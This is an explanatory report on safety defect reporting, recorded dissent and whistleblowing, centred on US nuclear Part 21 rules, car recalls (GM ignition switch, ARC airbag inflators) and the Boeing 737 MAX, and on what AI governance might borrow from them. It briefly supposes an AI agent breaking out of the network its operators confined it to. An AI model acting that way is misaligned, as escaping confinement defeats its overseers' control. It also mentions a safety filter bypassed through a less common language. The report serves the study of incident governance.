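# Reporting AI Safety Defects and Engineering Dissent

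## What are safety defect reports and recorded dissent?

A safety defect report is a notice from a product's maker or supplier telling a regulator that the product has a flaw that could cause serious harm. Recorded dissent is an engineer's written disagreement with a safety decision. The organisation keeps it with the decision, and someone with authority has to answer it. Both practices come from industries where one bad part can kill people. US law requires nuclear suppliers and car makers, among others, to report defects. Agencies such as NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, have formal procedures for staff who believe a decision is wrong. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have some reporting duties, but most of these cover events that have already done harm.

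### One part, one failed test

Suppose a car maker buys brake valves under a contract that requires each valve to close within 50 milliseconds. In a routine test, several take 70. The supplier's engineers think no driver would notice the difference, so they call it harmless and ship the batch. An engineer at the car maker reads the test sheet and disagrees. She thinks the delay could grow in cold weather and that a loaded car on a wet road might then stop too late, but nobody has told the regulator about the slow valves.

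The 70-millisecond reading is a deviation, meaning a departure from a specified requirement that nobody has yet judged to be a safety defect. Anyone with the contract and the test sheet can establish that. A safety defect is a flaw in a product, component or safeguard that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so. The test sheet alone isn't enough to identify one, because someone has to judge whether the deviation could cause serious harm on the road. US nuclear rules include this step in their definition of a defect. Under *§ 21.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a deviation in a part becomes a defect if, after an evaluation, it "could create a substantial safety hazard".

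Specifications usually include some margin, so many deviations are harmless. But a valve that meets the contract can still be defective if 50 milliseconds was the wrong figure. This matters a good deal for AI, where developers often have no precise specification and defects are therefore hard to define.

Once the cars are on the road, the valve might close late when a driver brakes, so that the car stops only inches from the one in front. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the car hits the one in front, that is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. Acting outside permitted limits is included mainly to cover software. For example, if an AI agent breaks out of the network its operators confined it to, that is an incident even if the agent damages nothing.

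Other people use these words differently. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) notes that in US aviation databases, an "accident" involves serious damage or casualties, while an "incident" is a precursor or near miss. Usage in AI is not settled, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events, whereas the EU's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) define incidents by harm that has occurred. A company might therefore have no incidents under the EU definition but dozens under the aviation one.

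*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not any harm has occurred yet. Safety engineers tend to call a condition that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security specialists call it a "vulnerability". A safety defect, as defined above, is a serious flaw.

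### Before the event and after it

An incident report can be filed only after something has happened. In the valve case, the failed test might come in January, the first sale in March and the first crash in September. A rule that covers only incidents leaves the regulator unaware of the defect until September. If the rule covers defects, the reporting clock (the time allowed between a defined trigger and a required report) can start once someone has judged the January result dangerous. At that point, the remedy may be as cheap as holding back a batch.

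US transport regulation has both incident reports and defect reports. Aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and vehicle safety defects go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of what AI regulation might borrow from other fields, includes both examples.

Years can pass between the two, as they did with an ignition switch for the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors (GM) cars. The supplier, Delphi, tested the switch in January 2002, and every set of samples fell below GM's specification for turning resistance, according to Fortune (2014). Cars with the switch could lose power without warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws* reports that GM did not correct the problem, in about 2.6 million cars, until 2014.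 By then the company itself attributed 13 deaths to the switch. A report in early 2002 would have reached the regulator before the switch went into production.

Early warning depends on someone finding and recognising the flaw, and some flaws stay hidden until a product is in use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests of AI before release miss failures that come from attacks, unexpected uses or new behaviour. So defect reports cannot replace incident reports. Near misses fall between the two in time, since the event has happened but the harm has not. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations using AI should collect near misses as evidence about the health of the whole system instead of treating them as individual users' anecdotes. High-risk industries already collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent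 for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements, uses separate indicators for near-miss coverage and for the existence of a legal duty to report incidents. That seems right, because such a duty can easily leave near misses out.

### When one judge can close the question

A duty to report defects begins when someone concludes that there is a defect. If that person decides there is no defect and nobody else has to check, no report goes out. Without a report, the regulator can't tell whether the part is harmless or was misjudged, whereas a crash would at least leave wreckage and witnesses.

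The GM switch failed in this way, but with the roles in the valve story reversed, since the supplier, Delphi, had the bad numbers and the customer's engineer approved them. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, had set the specification himself. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* says that a Delphi engineer told him a fix might crack parts of the switch, wear it out early and compromise its electrical functions, and DeGiorgio answered that in that case Delphi should do nothing. He later told investigators that he had not realised there was a safety risk. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reported no evidence that anyone else knew what he had approved.

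Other engineers at GM investigated complaints about the cars, but for over a decade they did not know that the switch was out of specification. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* describes how they also treated the loss of power as a customer satisfaction issue rather than a public safety issue. DeGiorgio's judgement in 2002 may have been an honest mistake. It did so much harm because nobody else examined it and no record of it reached the people looking for the cause.

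Having more people inside a company review a defect does not by itself inform the regulator. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an alert should have told pilots when the two sensors for angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) disagreed. The software delivered to Boeing tied this alert to an optional indicator, so it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen the option, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*. Boeing's engineers noticed the problem in 2017, and several company specialists reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect safety. An official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, said that Boeing waited 13 months before informing the agency in November 2018, according to Africanews' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* (2019). By then, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed.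 A second company board reviewed the issue in December 2018 and reached the same conclusion as the specialists, according to Boeing's own statement, carried by ASDNews (2019).

Boeing maintained that the alert only gave pilots supplementary information and had never been a safety feature. The company may have been right, but the regulator could not test that reasoning for 13 months because it did not know about the issue.

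Sending every deviation to the regulator would be a poor remedy, because a large manufacturer produces a steady stream of them and officials would have to find the few dangerous ones among many trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues report a similar worry about wide reporting duties for AI incidents, especially where someone must read each report by hand. Some filtering by companies is therefore hard to avoid, which raises the question of what happens to the flaws they filter out. The nuclear rule addresses this only in part. Under eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a supplier that decides it lacks the capability to evaluate a deviation must tell its customers within five working days, so that they can evaluate it. The section contains no matching duty for a supplier that evaluates the deviation itself and finds it harmless, so the confident valve supplier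 could keep quiet under such a rule.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

At the car maker, the engineer's manager sides with the supplier. The engineer can accept this, or she can record her dissent by asking the company to file her objection with the decision and have someone senior answer it. Recorded dissent makes the company reconsider the decision, though it doesn't prove her right. It also leaves later investigators the kind of document that GM's investigators did not have.

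NASA's governance handbook (2020) describes three positions that a team member can take on a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a "Formal Dissent". A dissenter must ask for the procedure by name. The two sides then write down together which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, and jointly present this to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The handbook requires a clear rationale and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition".

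NRC staff and contractors can file a differing professional opinion when they disagree with a position the agency has already established. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers positions still under review. Staff use the two about ten times a year or fewer, compared with thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The low count could mean that most disagreements are settled in conversation first, as they are supposed to be, but it could equally mean that people keep their doubts to themselves.

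Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, inside or outside the organisation. If the engineer takes her analysis of the valve to the highway regulator, she is blowing the whistle, even if she sends the same memo she wrote for her manager. A dissenter asks the organisation to reconsider, while a whistleblower turns to someone whose job is to receive such reports and who may be able to overrule or investigate the people in charge. The NRC's directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023) treats the two as separate. Employees keep their right to go to the agency's Inspector General, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress whether or not they use the directive's procedure.

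That separation is useful because recorded dissent stays within the organisation, and the last person to hear the appeal may be the one who most wanted the decision. Either course exposes the engineer to retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion or any other punishment for dissenting or reporting. Neither replaces the defect report that the company itself owes the regulator, whether or not any employee objects.

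### Who sees what in AI

The valve has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose a developer relies on a filter to block requests for help with making weapons, and its specification allows the filter to miss one such request in a thousand. A contractor finds that the filter misses one in fifty in a less common language. The contractor's summary calls the gap minor because few people write to the model in that language. An engineer at the developer points out that anyone can use a translation program to write in it. The filter clearly deviates from its specification, but as with the valve, there is still an argument over whether the deviation is a safety defect.

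The number of organisations holding part of the evidence changes. Some are suppliers, firms whose components or services the developer relies on.

| Party | What it can usually see that the others cannot |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models | It sees how it trained the model, how the safeguards work and what its internal tests found. |
| Cloud host, which supplies the computers | It sees activity on the machines and the network, including signs of a break-in that never show up in the model's answers. |
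| Data vendor, which collects, writes or labels training material | It sees where the material came from, who worked on it and which batches had errors. |
| Testing contractor, which runs tests for the developer | It sees the raw results, including the failed runs and faulty set-ups that a summary may omit. |
| External evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or examines safety practices | It sees how models from several developers respond to the same test, if they give it access. |
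| Deployer, which uses the model in its own product or work | It sees what the model does with real users, real data and the permissions that the deployer has given it. |
| Regulator | It sees reports from competing companies together, provided that they send them. |

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model. Automated monitoring does not solve this problem, and they cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

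A carmaker can list the models that use a particular valve, but an AI flaw may affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients do not share reports with others by default, so anyone who finds such a flaw has to notify each affected company separately. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, eight coordinate with other organisations in some way.

### Three things to disagree about

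People may disagree about whether a flaw exists. The valve supplier could say that the test rig was badly calibrated. AI developers can more easily make this kind of defence in good faith, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and a developer may see a behaviour as intended when an evaluator sees it as a failure. More testing can often narrow such disputes if the parties share their methods and results.

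People may agree that a flaw exists but disagree about whether it is serious enough to report. Nobody at Boeing denied that the software departed from its requirements, and DeGiorgio knew that the switch was below specification. Measurements help less with this kind of disagreement, because whether to report depends on how likely the bad circumstances are, how much harm would follow and how much doubt a company may resolve in its own favour.

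Or they may agree on both but disagree about who must report it. For example, the testing contractor may assume that the developer will tell the regulator, while the developer regards the fault as the deployer's and the deployer has never seen the test. The nuclear rule addresses such assumptions by excusing a responsible officer from reporting only if he or she has "actual knowledge" that someone has already notified the NRC in writing, according to eCFR.

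## How do nuclear rules make suppliers report defects?

The nuclear definitions quoted above come from Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21). The NRC issued it in 1977 to carry out section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Section 206 places the duty to report on individuals, namely the directors and responsible officers of any firm that builds, owns or operates a regulated nuclear facility, or supplies its components. They must notify the NRC "immediately" when they get information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of NRC requirements related to such a hazard. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* restates this duty and defines a responsible officer as a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work.

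A plant owner needs an NRC licence, which the agency can suspend, but a supplier such as a valve maker may not have one. Section 206 gives the NRC direct authority over such suppliers, which it could otherwise reach only through their customers. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) cites a 1977 speech describing Part 21, the rule that implements section 206, as one of the most controversial the Commission had ever issued. In 1977 the agency also conceded that it had too little experience to write a detailed rule, and promised to clarify the text later.

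### What counts as a defect

Part 21 applies to a "basic component". In a power reactor, this means safety equipment needed to contain the coolant, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. A valve in the emergency cooling system would qualify. Safety-related design, analysis, inspection, testing and consulting also count, so a laboratory that tests the valve can have the same duties as its manufacturer.

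Makers of ordinary catalogue products are exempt. Before a plant can use a "commercial grade item" in a safety role, an organisation must verify the characteristics that the item's safety function depends on, a process the rule calls dedication. That organisation must then evaluate deviations and report defects. For example, a firm that approves a catalogue bolt for a reactor has these duties, though the bolt's manufacturer can be exempt.

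Under Part 21, a deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document, or in certain approved designs and site permits. Evaluation means deciding whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, which eCFR defines as a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction" in the protection of public health and safety. The definition gives no numerical threshold for "major", so two competent engineers could read it correctly, agree on every measurement and still reach different conclusions about the same deviation.

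A part that matches its contract can still be reportable. The definition of a defect also includes a condition that could contribute to a plant exceeding a safety limit in its operating licence, and an error in a certified design that could create a substantial safety hazard. These clauses partly solve the problem of the brake valve whose contract contained the wrong figure.

The main definition covers only components "delivered to a purchaser", but Part 21 does not explain what delivery means. The NRC staff took it to mean that the purchaser had accepted the part after a receiving inspection. They found suppliers misreading the term, and some had therefore taken longer than the rule allows to evaluate a deviation.

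### A faulty valve, day by day

Suppose a supplier has delivered emergency cooling valves that must open within ten seconds. It tests spares from the same batch and finds they take fourteen. On 15 December 2025, one of its engineers opens a form to record the problem, and completes it on Thursday 8 January 2026.

The reporting clock starts at "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the documentation that first identifies the deviation. Under that definition, the clock starts on 8 January. The later deadlines in the table follow from section 21.21, eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, and assume the supplier uses all the time available at each step.

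| What the supplier must do | Time allowed | Latest date | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the evaluation or send the NRC an interim report | 60 days from discovery | Monday 9 March | 60 |
| Tell a director or responsible officer about a defect | 5 working days from the end of the evaluation | Monday 16 March | 67 |
| Give the NRC a first notice by fax or telephone | 2 days from the officer receiving the information | Wednesday 18 March | 69 |
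| Send the NRC a written report | 30 days from the officer receiving the information | Wednesday 15 April | 97 |

If the supplier finishes its evaluation on time, the NRC can wait up to 69 days to hear of the defect and up to 97 for the full report. A public holiday among the five working days would add a day. These are outer limits, since the firm must also evaluate the deviation and inform the officer "as soon as practicable". A supplier that knew in January that the valves were dangerous could not lawfully wait until March to tell its officers.

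The written report must identify the component and its supplier, describe the hazard, and give the number and location of the parts in use or on order. It must also state the corrective action, who is responsible for it and how long it will take, along with any advice to customers. The NRC can then work out which other plants have the valve.

If the supplier cannot finish its evaluation by 9 March, its interim report must describe the deviation and state when the evaluation will end. Section 21.21 sets no limit on that date, but the NRC will know about the valves by day 60.

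These rules create slightly odd incentives. A supplier that is still unsure on day 60 must write to the NRC that day, while one that has just concluded that the valves are dangerous has up to nine more days to do so. The firm doesn't have to notify the NRC at all only if it finds no defect.

A supplier that doesn't know how its customer will use a part can hand the evaluation over to the customer, but this adds to the delay. Suppose the valve maker decides only on 9 March that it cannot judge the hazard, and takes the permitted five working days to tell its customer, a firm that builds complete cooling systems, on 16 March. If the customer documents the deviation the same day, a literal reading of the rules gives it another 60 days, until 15 May. Its first notice could then reach the NRC on 24 May, 136 days after the original discovery, and its written report on 21 June, day 164. Any time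 the customer took to document the deviation would add to these totals. The customer might also be unable to judge the hazard and pass the evaluation to the next firm in the chain.

When the clock starts can also be disputed. The NRC staff said in 2012 that discovery happens when someone initiates the problem report, which in this example would be 15 December, but the definition refers to the report's completion. The difference here is 24 days, and slow paperwork could make it longer. NRC inspectors had found suppliers interpreting "discovery" in different ways and had cited them for missing deadlines. In some cases the confusion had delayed reports of substantial safety hazards.

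### Contracts, notices and personal liability

A small supplier may never have read Part 21, so Section 21.31 requires every purchaser covered by the rule to state in its orders for basic components that Part 21 applies. This is a flow-down clause, a contract term that passes a customer's legal reporting duty on to its supplier. The supplier must include the same term in its own orders for basic components, so the duty can reach several tiers of subcontractors.

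In practice, the clause sometimes didn't reach suppliers. According to the NRC, inspectors found purchasers who had left necessary requirements out of their orders. Others invoked either Part 21 or the matching quality-assurance rules, but not both. Some suppliers could not say definitely whether their parts were safety-related. An engineer at such a firm would have little reason to think that federal rules might require reporting a slow valve.

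To inform workers directly, section 21.6 requires firms to post section 206, Part 21 and their own reporting procedures in a conspicuous place on their US premises. If posting the regulations or procedures is impracticable, a firm may instead post section 206 with a notice that describes them, names the person who takes reports and states where workers can read the documents.

Under section 21.61, a director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give a required notice is personally liable to a civil penalty. Licence holders can also face a civil penalty for failing to notify the NRC, whether or not they did so knowingly, and wilful violations can be criminal. An officer can delegate the telephone call but remains responsible for it.

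The knowledge test makes it important which findings reach an officer. Under the procedures that section 21.21 requires, staff must inform an officer if the evaluation finds a defect or a breach related to a substantial safety hazard. They need not pass on a finding that a deviation is harmless. An engineer who wrongly decides that a valve's deviation is harmless can therefore settle the matter without any executive learning of it, in which case an executive can hardly have knowingly failed to report it.

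Part 21 provides no appeal for a colleague who thinks the evaluation is wrong, and an engineer at the valve maker cannot use the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions. But under section 21.2, individuals may report a known or suspected defect directly to the NRC, and so may makers of commercial grade items that have no duty to report. The agency withholds the reporter's identity as far as the law allows. In the eCFR text, it still offers to accept collect calls about nuclear safety problems.

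### Where a disagreement disappears

Every Part 21 case involves at least a supplier and a customer, and each may evaluate the same deviation. The NRC acknowledged in 2012 that the rule falls short when they disagree. The rule does not divide responsibility between them or, outside the handover described above, require them to talk to each other. Inspectors had seen suppliers and customers disagree about whether to report, sometimes over the technical details. They had also seen plants report as a precaution when they did not need to.

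An open disagreement between a supplier and its customer is less worrying than a case where only one of them has evaluated the problem. If the valve maker considers the slow valves harmless but a customer who knows about them concludes they are a defect, the customer must still report it, whatever the supplier's opinion. The NRC then receives one report instead of the two it might have received.

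The NRC staff described how a supplier can remain unaware of a serious problem with its part. A plant finds a deviation in the part and evaluates it for the plant's own use. If the plant concludes that no substantial safety hazard could result, perhaps because a second valve would do the job, it has satisfied Part 21 and need not even tell the supplier. Another plant may rely on the same part where failure would be serious, but the supplier does not know to check its other sales.

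If a supplier keeps a finding of "no defect" to itself, a plant engineer who would have disagreed may never hear of it. She then has no finding to dissent from, and the NRC receives neither the supplier's opinion nor hers.

One safeguard against this is that firms must keep their evaluations of all deviations, including those that found no defect, for at least five years and let the NRC inspect them. Suppliers must also keep a list of purchasers for ten years after delivery. An inspector who suspects that a valve is defective can therefore read the firm's reasoning and trace its customers, but someone has to suspect a problem first. Five years is also short. Under a comparable rule, GM could have discarded a 2002 evaluation of its ignition switch in 2007, seven years before it corrected the problem.

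### What the 2011 audit found

Section 21.2(c) gives operating plants another way to meet their Part 21 duties, by evaluating potential defects and reporting them under the NRC's rules for events at reactors. The NRC added this option in 1991 to reduce duplicate reports. Its Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, later examined whether this option had also allowed defects to go unreported.

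The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) explains that Part 21 covers defects that could cause a loss of safety function, while the event reporting rules generally require an actual loss. If a manufacturing defect makes one cooling-water pump fail but the backup pumps still work, there may be no reportable event, even though every pump of that model could have the same fault.

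Some plant operators had concluded that if the event rules required no report, Part 21 required none either. The NRC had encouraged this reading by stating, in the explanation it published with the 1991 amendment, that an evaluation finding no reportable event would satisfy Part 21. In guidance from 2000, it added that only uninstalled "parts on the shelf" might be reportable as defects without being reportable as events. Some NRC inspectors at the plants read the rule the same way.

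The audit's main numbers were:

- NRC staff reviewed event reports from December 2009 to September 2010 and identified 24 that had implications under Part 21 but that plants had not reported under it.
- The auditors found 11 event reports with apparent unreported defects from June 2009 to June 2010. NRC staff agreed about five of them. They disagreed about the rest or could not tell from the information available.
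- Four of seven senior resident inspectors described plants that stopped evaluating a defective component once they had decided that it had caused no reportable event.
- Operators representing at least 28% of the fleet did not, as standard practice, report defects unless the event rules also required it. With 104 reactors in operation, that is about 29.
- The NRC had imposed no civil penalty or significant enforcement action on a plant operator for a lapse in Part 21 reporting in at least eight years.

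Adding the counts of 24 and 11 together could count the same case twice, because the review periods overlap. The staff's response to the 11 also shows how hard it is to identify a defect from an event report. But both searches used event reports, so they would have missed any defect that had not yet contributed to an event. Those are the defects for which Part 21 offers the most advance warning. The auditors also read one quarter of control-room logs from three reactors and concluded that for every reported failure of a safety-related component, several others fell below the event threshold. They did not establish how many of those failures came from defects.

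I find the 28% figure more revealing because it describes a policy and does not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular part. That policy also went largely unchecked, because the NRC's standard inspection programme did not require inspectors to examine how plants reported defects. The NRC Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations. The first was to revise Part 21 to conform fully to section 206, and others called for clearer guidance and for adding defect reporting to routine inspections.

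### Guidance in place of a new rule

In September 2011 the NRC staff had already issued an interim position that a plant met its Part 21 duties if its evaluation led to an event report. If the evaluation led to no report, the plant still had to check the deviation against Part 21. In December 2012 the NRC proposed a longer list of changes in its regulatory basis, the document that makes the case for amending a rule. Little of this appears in the rule in force in mid-2026.

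| Subject | Change under consideration in 2012 | Text in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Count from the start of the problem documentation | Counts from its completion |
| Supplier that cannot evaluate | Send a detailed written notice, after which the purchaser "must" evaluate | No set content for the notice, and the purchaser "may" evaluate |
| Flow-down clause | Name the quality-assurance requirements as well as Part 21 | Names Part 21 only |
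| Exemption when the NRC already knows | Apply only if the earlier notice cites Part 21 and contains the required details | Applies if someone has notified the NRC in writing |
| Operating plants | Reword the provision that lets them use event reports | The provision remains and now covers Part 53 plants |

The staff also considered making purchasers tell their suppliers about deviations, which would have closed the gap described above when a plant finds a part harmless in its own use. They decided a legal requirement would probably add burden "with minimal safety gains" and preferred to encourage the practice in guidance. This is hard to reconcile with their warning, in the same discussion, that the gap could leave potential defects unreported. Sending the supplier a copy of an evaluation the plant already has to keep doesn't seem like a heavy burden.

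The NRC ended the rulemaking in April 2016. *Status of Recommendations* (Ordaz, 2017), a memorandum from the NRC office for new reactors, attributes the decision to "Project Aim 2020 rebaselining", a review of the agency's priorities. The staff instead endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, in a regulatory guide in April 2018. The Inspector General's reply, also titled *Status of Recommendations* (Baker, 2018), accepted this as meeting the intent of the recommendation to revise the rule and closed the last of the five recommendations.

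Guidance addressed part of the problem, because the NRC had gone more than 40 years without a formal guide to evaluating and reporting under Part 21, and much of the audit concerned confusion caused by the agency's own documents. The NRC had also closed the recommendations about its event-reporting guidance and its inspections by then. But a regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to comply and creates no new duty. NRC staff had written in 2012 that guidance alone was unlikely to fix the missing quality terms in contracts. Baker verified that the new guides existed and covered the right subjects, but gave no new count of unreported defects, so the memorandum doesn't show whether plants had started to report more of them.

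### Part 53 and the revisions of 2025 and 2026

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors. Section 53.605, in eCFR's *Reporting of defects and noncompliance*, gives holders of construction permits and manufacturing licences a reporting duty like the one in Part 21. It also applies to combined licences, which cover both building and operating a plant, until the NRC makes the finding that ends the construction stage. The deadlines and definitions are the same as in Part 21, and a firm that complies with section 53.605 has met its equivalent Part 21 duties.

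The new section usefully goes further by also requiring licence holders to report a significant breakdown in their quality-assurance programme that could have produced a defect, whether or not it did. If a builder's inspectors had skipped a year of weld checks, for example, the builder might have to report the lapse even if every weld later proved sound. Evaluations must also stay on file for at least ten years, twice as long as under Part 21.

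Section 50.55(e) already imposed a similar duty on plants under construction with older types of licence. In 2012 the NRC staff considered merging that duty into Part 21 and asked whether suppliers should report breakdowns too. Instead, there are now three sets of closely related provisions, and Part 53 makes the licence holder responsible for reporting breakdowns. Once a Part 53 plant is operating, it can use event reports to meet its Part 21 duties, as older plants do.

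Direct changes to Part 21 have been modest so far. The March 2026 amendments mostly added Part 53 to its lists of licences and updated the definitions to match. A December 2025 amendment put an expiry date on section 21.4, under which only written interpretations by the NRC's General Counsel bind the agency. eCFR shows that this section will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The reporting duties have no expiry date.

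Larger changes are possible. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 21 among the parts that two pending rules would affect, but does not describe the changes. One of the rules would create Part 57, a separate licensing framework for microreactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes the framework as a route to rapid licensing and high-volume deployment. The NRC proposed the rule in May 2026 and plans to finalize it in January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

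The other, on "regulatory enhancements" for reactor licensing and oversight, was scheduled to be proposed on 14 September 2026 and made final on 31 March 2027. It is probably the broad overhaul that Hale (2026) reported on 11 September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. That overhaul would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants, and aims to remove outdated requirements. If these rules only add new licence types to Part 21, as the March amendments mostly did, little will change for suppliers. Changing the deadlines, or the provision that lets operating plants rely on event reports, would matter far more.

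## What happens when a maker, a supplier and a regulator disagree about a defect?

A nuclear supplier that finds its own deviation harmless can keep the evaluation on file without telling anyone. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices also judge their own products before any official does. Their US regulators are NHTSA for cars, the FAA for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. These agencies differ in how they learn about a company's judgement and how they challenge it.

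| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect is related to safety | The manufacturer determines that a defect has caused, or could cause, a failure on a set list | The manufacturer starts a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health |
| Time allowed | 5 working days | 24 hours | 10 working days |
| Written reasons for not reporting | The reporting rule requires none | The reporting rule requires none | The manufacturer must keep them for inspectors |

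### How car makers and suppliers share the duty

*Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the five-day limit for cars. The five days begin when the company itself determines that there is a defect, so the limit does not yet apply to a company that is still studying a fault. To address this, NHTSA penalises firms that take too long to decide. In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the agency stated that it routinely does this, including where a firm had delayed partly because it hadn't found the cause.

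The first report must identify the vehicles and describe the defect. The company must also supply a chronology of the events behind its decision, including when it received warranty claims and field reports. The chronology can reveal a slow decision, but only after the company has decided that there is a defect.

A manufacturer can also accept that a defect exists but argue that it is too minor to need a recall. It must still report the defect, but it can then petition NHTSA for an exemption on the ground that the defect is "inconsequential" to safety. GM filed such a petition for another group of airbag inflators, and NHTSA denied it in 2020. These petitions put disagreements about how serious a defect is on record, though a company that denies the defect altogether has no reason to file one.

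For parts fitted to new cars, who must report a defect depends on how many car makers use the part. If only one does, a report from either the supplier or the car maker counts for both. If several do, the supplier must report the part and each car maker must report its own vehicles. The supplier must also list every manufacturer that bought the part, which helps NHTSA find other affected cars. Car makers are responsible for defects in the parts they install.

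NHTSA also collects data that might point to a defect before anyone has concluded that there is one. Its *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) created this early-warning system, set out in Part 579. Manufacturers send in data that include incidents involving death or injury. Suppliers of original parts report less, mainly certain claims and notices about deaths. NHTSA can order companies to report more, as it has since done for crashes involving automated driving.

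If NHTSA thinks a manufacturer has wrongly denied a defect, it can ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, give the manufacturer the information behind it and publish a notice. It must then let the manufacturer and the public respond, in writing, at a public meeting or both. The head of the agency can make a final decision and order a recall only after that, and the manufacturer may challenge the order in court.

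### Eight years of exploding inflators

ARC Automotive, a company in Knoxville, Tennessee, makes inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. ARC sells them to firms that build airbag modules, and those firms sell the modules to car makers. Another supplier, Delphi, made about 11 million inflators of the same design under licence until 2004.

Each of these inflators has only one opening for gas to escape. ARC joins the canister by spinning one piece of metal against another until friction melts them together, which leaves waste metal called weld flash. If loose flash blocks the opening, pressure can build until the centre of the canister splits and pieces fly through the airbag.

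The first known rupture happened in 2009 in a 2002 Chrysler minivan, and NHTSA learned of it through a complaint. After a second rupture, in a Kia, the agency opened an investigation in July 2015. It ordered car makers and inflator makers to report any suspected rupture on the road. In July 2016, a driver in Canada died when an ARC inflator ruptured in a Hyundai. NHTSA then ordered ARC to report ruptures during factory tests as well, and ARC reported 34 involving front airbags.

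A joint team of car makers, module makers, ARC and NHTSA began work in 2017 and studied 14 of the test ruptures. It concluded that excess pressure had caused all 14, and each inflator had signs of a blocked opening. ARC responded by adding an automated borescope, a camera that checks the inside of each inflator for debris, to every relevant production line by June 2018. By March 2023 ARC had rejected 195,166 inflators because of these checks. NHTSA knew of no inflator that had passed the check and later ruptured on the road.

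Meanwhile, car makers were recalling inflators one lot at a time. A lot is what one production line makes in one shift. Each recall covered between 36 and 2,687 vehicles. Inflators from other lots kept rupturing. In the seventh US case, in March 2023, surgeons removed a piece of metal from a Michigan driver's airway.

On 27 April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators. ARC refused on 11 May, in a letter published in the agency's file (ARC Automotive, 2023). GM agreed to recall about 994,000 vehicles, which ARC described as a precaution. In September NHTSA issued an initial decision that the inflators were defective. It now put their number at 52 million, according to Fortune's *The feds wants to force a Tennessee company to recall 52 million* (2023). ARC and a son of someone killed by a rupture spoke at the public meeting on 5 October.

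NHTSA revised the decision in August 2024 to cover about 51 million inflators in 49 million vehicles from 13 manufacturers. It counted seven ruptures in the United States, which had killed one person and injured at least seven, and four abroad, including the fatal one in Canada.

The changing totals show how hard it was to trace a part through two layers of customers. ARC said it could not match the 67 million figure to its own records. In 2023, car makers were still working out which of their models had the inflators, and owners had no easy way to check, according to TRT World's *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*.

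### Seven ruptures out of how many?

ARC mainly argued that seven ruptures among 67 million inflators, or about one in 9.6 million, did not amount to a defect. It called the ruptures random "one-off" manufacturing anomalies that the small recalls had already dealt with. NHTSA counted only the inflators that had deployed in crashes, an estimated 1,349,802, and got one rupture in every 192,829 deployments, about 50 times ARC's rate.

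NHTSA's figure is the better measure of the danger to someone in a crash, because an inflator that has never deployed has not had a chance to rupture. The figure is still uncertain because it is based on seven events and an estimate of deployments that the agency had roughly halved since 2023.

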